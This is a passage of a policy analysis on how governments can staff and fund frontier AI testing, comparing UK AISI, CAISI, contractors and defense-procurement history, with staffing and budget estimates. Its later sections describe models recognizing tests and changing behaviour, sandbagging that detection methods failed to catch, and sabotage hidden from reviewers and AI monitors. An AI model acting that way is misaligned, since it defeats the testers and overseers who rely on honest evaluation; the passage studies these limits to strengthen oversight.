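Governments can also borrow people in an emergency. LawAI found that most American specialists who could help in an AI crisis work outside government, and that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most restricted information can take more than a year, and noncitizens generally can't get one. LawAI therefore proposes a reserve corps whose members would get clearances in advance, train together, and leave their normal jobs for short periods when the government called them up.

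A reserve would suit a crisis that lasts for weeks, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that keeps spreading. It would have helped less in June 2026, when the government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models three days after their release. If a company's model caused the crisis, its engineers would understand that model best, but many would have a conflict of interest because they owned shares in the company. Other employers might refuse to release experts they needed for their own defenses. LawAI adds that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to pick the right people, so the government would need some specialists of its own to use the reserve well.

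Governments can also use a company's technical capacity through a partnership. CAISI agreed to develop tests with Scale AI in February 2025, and the first one, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and Scale ran the test on about 30 models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

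Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and decide what to do about them. This division of labor is sensible, but Scale has conflicts of interest. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Scale has long sold training data to AI developers. Fenkell stressed that the questions must stay secret, because models learn tests that circulate widely. CAISI would need some way to check that the questions stay secret.

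In 2025 the European Commission tried to make up for its lack of technical capacity by inviting bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, to help its AI Office. The contracts covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and other risks, as well as software for testing agents. The total is about an eighth of UK AISI's yearly budget. The money can buy useful tests, but the office's own staff must still decide whether a supplier has done the work properly.

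Smaller countries have shared the work through their international network of testing bodies. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Pooling suited this exercise because no single country has native speakers of all ten languages who also know how to evaluate AI, and the work didn't depend on secret information. Tests for weapons knowledge are harder to share, and a developer that trusts two governments with an unreleased model may not want to give twelve governments access.

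Countries can also accept someone else's evaluation, as many did with the 737 MAX. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so its mistakes affected airlines around the world. After the second crash, China was the first to ground the aircraft, two days before the United States, and European regulators insisted on their own review before they let it fly again. Governments that all rely on UK AISI would save a lot of money, but they would have no independent check if it missed something.

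### What a government can't hand over

Outsiders can build simulated networks, recruit volunteers for uplift studies and rerun routine tests on each new version of a model, often better than civil servants could. Some other work has to stay with the government's own technical staff, whichever arrangement it chooses.

Government staff have to choose which danger to test for and what result would be alarming. Under the Common Criteria, vendors could drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and an AI developer that set its own questions could similarly avoid testing for its model's flaws. The government should also own the test data, the tools and the unpublished questions, so that it can change suppliers without starting again.

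Government staff also have to repeat some of the outsiders' tests themselves. Repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Running tests also helps staff stay able to judge outside work, because engineers who only read other people's reports gradually lose that ability, which is roughly what happened at NASA after 1996. So it is worth having government staff run a few complete evaluations each year, even when a contractor would charge less.

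Finally, someone in government has to interpret the results and advise the people who decide. The Army gave too much of that role to Boeing in Future Combat Systems. Government also has to use the expertise it already has. In the 1990s the Navy's program office let contractors use a titanium alloy for the torpedo tube doors of the submarine *Seawolf* without consulting the Navy's own research laboratory, which had shown years earlier that some titanium alloys can crack in seawater. The Navy found the problem only because a hinge pin of the same alloy happened to break in a workshop.

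These jobs don't require a large staff. If outside testers employed 300 people on frontier models, the government would need about 30 specialists under the Defense Science Board's 10% rule, slightly more than CAISI's regular appropriation can pay for. The number should be higher, because the rule was for people who supervise contractors, and these specialists would also run tests.

| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | Who pays the tester | Who can refuse access | When the tester is wrong |
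|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff with strong powers (Naval Reactors) | Government engineers, alongside contractors | Taxpayers | No supplier that wants the work | The same organization must explain the failure and fix it |
| Own staff without powers (UK AISI, CAISI) | Government testers, except on how companies train models | Taxpayers | The developer | The body loses credibility but faces no set penalty |
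| Contracted laboratory | Mostly the laboratory | The agency that sponsors it | The sponsor, and any developer with no legal duty to cooperate | The sponsor can end the contract but may have no substitute |
| The maker's own staff (Boeing) | Mostly the maker | The maker | The maker can keep information from the regulator | The public suffers first; fines and stricter rules come later |
| Private tester that the developer chooses | The private tester | Probably the developer | Any developer that stays out | The tester can lose its license, and its clients their legal protection |
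| Private tester that a clearinghouse assigns | The private tester | Companies, through a common fund | Any developer that stays out | The tester can lose its accreditation |
| Emergency reserve | The experts and their employers | Mostly taxpayers | The employer, by not releasing staff | The experts go home and the agency answers for the mistake |
| Testing shared among states | Several governments, unevenly | Taxpayers in each country | The developer | Every country that relied on the result shares the error |

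## Does the defense record predict failure in AI testing?

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it needs at least a few dozen specialists of its own who can judge AI models. The Pentagon spent forty years trying to find enough people who could judge software, and mostly failed. A pessimist could argue that AI testing will go the same way:

1. Defense software programs failed often, and they kept failing for decades.
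2. A main cause was that the government had too little technical judgment of its own.
3. Testing frontier models takes at least as much technical judgment.
4. The causes of the shortage remain.

So governments will fail at testing frontier AI.

### How well the pessimist's argument holds up

Defense software has often failed, as ECSS and OCX did. But auditors mostly study programs in trouble, and some large systems, such as the Navy's Aegis, worked well. This record suggests that some AI testing bodies will fail, but not that all of them will.

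It is harder to show that lack of skill was a main cause. The Air Force's 1989 study of 17 systems supports that claim, but better engineers on OCX would have faced the same pressure to report good news. Lack of skill was probably one of several main causes, along with the size of the programs, the budget rules and officials' incentives.

Testing an AI model takes less judgment than overseeing a weapons program because there is less work to do. Future Combat Systems grew to an estimated 95 million lines of code, while UK AISI and one outside firm built the Zero Energy range in five months. Testers don't have to make the model work, and a botched evaluation usually wastes weeks, not years. They also get more practice, since a team that tests a dozen models a year can learn from its mistakes on each one, while a Pentagon program manager often leaves before the system arrives.

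AI testing may still be harder than weapons testing in other ways. Weapons testers can compare a system with its specification, but nobody has written a specification for a safe general-purpose model. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, Khan (2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Bad testing is also harder to notice than a satellite control system that is years late, because a report that misses a dangerous ability looks just like a sound report on a harmless model. Testing bodies may therefore be failing more often than their public record suggests.

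The causes of the shortage persist more in some countries than in others. No government can match the top AI salaries, but Britain fixed much of its slow hiring and poor selection without changing the law. The United States has done less. Most of the weapons programs that GAO examined reported workforce problems, and CAISI still has no permanent director. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. A government can evidently reduce the shortage if its leaders want to, so the defense record is much stronger evidence that AI testing will fail in the United States than that it will fail in governments generally.

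### The record of the Pentagon's testers

UK AISI and CAISI don't run programs, so they have more in common with the Pentagon's testers than with its program offices. The pessimist is therefore also wrong to compare them with program offices.

Those testers have a better record. Small teams of government employees often found serious faults in products that contractors had spent years building, including the F-35's software and the weapons the testers hacked, though we know less about the faults they missed.

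Officials ignored many of the defense testers' findings, and the Pentagon kept accepting F-35s that couldn't fight. If AI testing follows this pattern, the testers' findings will be correct but will have little effect on officials' decisions.

AI developers have so far responded better than weapons programs did, at least when the repair was cheap. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but a security patch costs a company far less than a delayed release. There is still no clear public case in which a government tester's finding stopped a release the developer wanted, so we don't know whether companies would act on findings when doing so was expensive. The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost a company a lot, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with it.

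### The optimist's argument

An optimist would start from Britain:

1. One government built a capable testing body within three years.
2. Other governments can copy its methods.
3. The result will last.

So governments can build enough capacity to test frontier AI.

Britain has succeeded, although the public record contains little about tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But one success shows only that the task is possible. The United States founded its institute in the same year, with almost the same pay ceiling and most of the leading developers in the country, but it has less than a third of Britain's staff. We can't predict from two such different results how a third government would do.

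Some of Britain's methods are easy to copy. Anyone can download Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and many countries could let engineers choose other engineers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's early start is harder to copy. UK AISI could offer recruits access to unreleased models from several companies when hardly any other government could. The tenth country to found an institute can offer that only if developers agree to another tester, and it has to compete with the first nine for staff. Even the European Commission, which was due to gain far stronger legal powers, got access to Claude Mythos Preview well after Britain did. A few more governments could probably repeat what Britain did, but not dozens.

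Whether the result lasts depends partly on politicians. UK AISI began under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, survived Labour's victory in 2024, and was promised more money after Andy Burnham became prime minister, so it doesn't rely on a single sponsor. But every government so far has wanted it, and no law would protect it from one that didn't. The US government closed its technology office 18F with a single email after about eleven years of work.

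The institute also depends on companies that can stop cooperating. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposal Khan analyzed, accurately lists the company's work with CAISI and UK AISI alongside voluntary commitments, which is not very reassuring. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that voluntary sharing will prove insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. If a leading developer stopped supplying unreleased models, UK AISI would keep its staff and could test the public version, but it would learn about new dangers at the same time as everyone else.

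### How many people would it take?

Both arguments depend on how much work the testing takes. Suppose a government tests 12 major model releases a year in four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and safeguards. If five people spend three weeks on each area for each release, the work takes 12 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 720 person-weeks a year. At 45 working weeks a year, that is roughly 16 full-time staff.

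The average of 16 people understates the staff needed, because each release takes 20 people at once for three weeks. A staff of 16 couldn't fully test even one model on schedule, and if two companies released models in the same week, the government would need 40.

The estimate also leaves out most of the work. The Institute for Progress budgets $24.6 million a year for CAISI to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. It expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work after building the first set. Recent cyber results suggest that tests need updating sooner. The first two models to beat Zero Energy did so every time they finished a run, so their success rates can't show which is better at hacking.

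The table below adds the missing work. Its assumptions are guesses, but other people can replace them with their own.

| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 12 releases, 4 areas, 5 people for 3 weeks | 16 |
| Building new tests | 2 a year in each area, 8 people for 22 weeks each | 31 |
| Retesting changed models | 2 changes per release, 4 areas, 2 people for 1 week | 4 |
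| Security | 5 people to watch tests day and night, 5 to maintain the systems | 10 |
| Research on better methods | A fixed team | 15 |
| Allowance for newcomers | A quarter of staff still learning the job | 25 |
| **Total** | | **101** |

The security row covers the live monitoring that UK AISI lacked when its agents attacked outsiders in July. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. The allowance for newcomers is based on an average stay of two years, with no useful work in the first six months. If the average stay were four years, the total would fall to 87.

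The estimated total of 101 specialists is close to the number of technical staff at UK AISI. The match is weak support for the estimate, because the institute's experience shaped several of the assumptions, but it suggests that a hundred specialists is a reasonable number for the job. CAISI's regular budget pays for enough people to test one release at a time but would leave few to build anything new.

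Doubling the releases to 24 a year would raise the total staff from 101 to 128, or by about a quarter, because testers can reuse the same tests on every model. A fifth risk area would require another 17 people, nearly as many as eight extra releases, so new kinds of danger may strain a testing body more than new companies do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many more companies could produce frontier models if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, and that this would stretch regulators' scarce resources. In June 2026, Khan still counted only about five frontier developers.

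Faster testing wouldn't save much either. If each area took one week instead of three, the total would fall only to 87.

### What the funding proposals would buy

The Institute for Progress's figures can be used to estimate how many people a budget would fund. Adding 10% to its $350,000 per employee for other overheads, and then 18% for contracts and computing, gives a total of about $454,000 per employee.

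| Proposal for CAISI | Per year | Approximate staff at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10m | 22 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20m | 44 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26m | 57 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27m | 59 |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2m | 130 |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | $84m | 185 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100m | 220 |

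The 101 specialists in the estimate above would also need managers and support staff. At the Institute for Progress's ratio of one for every six to ten technical employees, the full staff would be 111 to 118 people and would cost $50 million to $54 million a year. That cost is about twice the White House request and a little less than Egan and colleagues propose.

The larger figures include work other than testing. The $84 million budget would also pay for CAISI to represent the United States in international standards bodies, coordinate with industry and analyze foreign AI projects with the intelligence agencies. The Institute for Progress calculated this figure from a list of tasks, so it is easy to check. The institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. That comparison isn't very useful, because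 the number of models to test doesn't depend on the size of the government.

Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July that CAISI would probably need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But when he withdrew his amendment for that amount, he said no one could yet know exactly what the center would need. His figure is best read as a guess that CAISI's duties will grow.

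Hardly anyone in this debate argues that $10 million is enough. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" to recruit experts for tours of duty. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by a free-market think tank, also calls for expanding CAISI's capacity. Yet FedScoop reported that CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years. The spending agreement quoted by Federal Budget IQ provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

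The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund doesn't solve the problem. Egan and colleagues say agencies usually have to repay such loans in full within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of the loan, and 20% had already been repaid. Egan and colleagues couldn't determine whether the repayments come out of CAISI's own appropriation. If they do, the center will have less money for staff in later years.

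CAISI might achieve more with a budget that rose over three years, and that recruits could rely on, than with a larger sum all at once. UK AISI needed almost three years, special hiring rules and steady political support to recruit its hundred or so technical staff. If Congress gave CAISI $84 million next year, the center would have to hire well over a hundred people while it lacked a permanent director. It would probably spend much of the money on contractors, and it would need more engineers of its own to judge their work.

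### Can testers judge a model that knows more than they do?

More staff will help only if people can still judge the models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, including UK AISI's evaluations and the rules for software that helps judges sentence offenders. The sentencing software is simple, and outsiders can't check it mainly because the vendor keeps it secret, which a court could solve by ordering disclosure. Rost argues that disclosure does much less for frontier models, because a model can recognize a test and change its behavior, and even full access to its weights and training records doesn't solve that problem.

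Rost admits that the six cases can't show whether oversight weakens because models are more capable or because governments and companies designed the institutions badly. The most capable models in the sample also have some of the weakest rules, which companies wrote for themselves. The distinction matters because a government can repair a badly designed institution but can't make its staff smarter than every new model.

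Testers can judge a model that is more capable than they are when the result is easy to check. In a cyber range, for example, they can see whether the model took control of the network, even if they hadn't thought of the attack themselves. This is one reason UK AISI's cyber results are much clearer than its other findings.

Other results are hard to check. If a model writes a plan for making a dangerous virus, nobody can safely test it, so experts have to judge it by reading it. They may wrongly dismiss a method they have never seen. A model that sabotages software could also hide the fault too well for reviewers to find. In both cases, the testers' knowledge limits what they can find, and a good score becomes weaker evidence of safety as the model improves.

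Testers can partly get around this by breaking a long task into steps that experts can check, or by planting known faults to see whether their methods find them. UK AISI did something similar in its sandbagging exercise. Its detection methods proved unreliable, but the exercise showed the institute how far it could trust them, which an ordinary evaluation wouldn't have done.

### Help from the companies being tested

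AI can also help testers keep up. Models already grade answers, search for jailbreaks and read long records of what other models did. In the estimate above, if such tools halved the labor of building, running and repeating tests, the total would fall from 101 people to about 67.

Testers have to check the tools too. Suppose staff reread 100 randomly chosen records that an AI reviewer had marked as harmless, and find no mistakes. The reviewer's true error rate is then probably below 3%, because at a 3% rate a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time. That is accurate enough for estimating an average score. But if the reviewer marked 50,000 records as harmless, as many as 1,500 could be mistakes at that rate, and one of them could be a serious act of sabotage.

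The best tools usually come from the companies being tested. A model might share blind spots with another model from the same developer, and a government that sends secret test questions to a company's servers may reveal what it plans to test. The company can also withdraw the tool. A government can reduce these risks by having one company's model check another's, or by running open-weight models on its own machines. But open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so a government that used only open-weight models would often judge the newest models with weaker ones.

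Companies also influence testers through politics. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman planned to ask Congress for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI wanted the department to add experts in cybersecurity and biological weapons. Altman also opposed requiring government approval before release. The request for money was sensible, and most independent observers agree with it. But a respected tester that can't block a release is convenient for a developer, because its tests make the product look safer and take little time.

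OpenAI's proposal would make testing by CAISI mandatory before release but let a developer go ahead if the center missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace. With CAISI's current budget, two large releases in the same month might cause the requirement to lapse for one of them.

OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop its measurement methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that this would quickly give the government expertise it lacks, but argues that the government could acquire models, methods and talent for itself. A testing body that keeps revising its standards is open to influence from whichever party knows most, which for now is usually the developer. Khan thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because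 there are so few frontier developers. Companies could still teach the testers useful things, but the government would need enough staff of its own to reject a method that favored the company proposing it.
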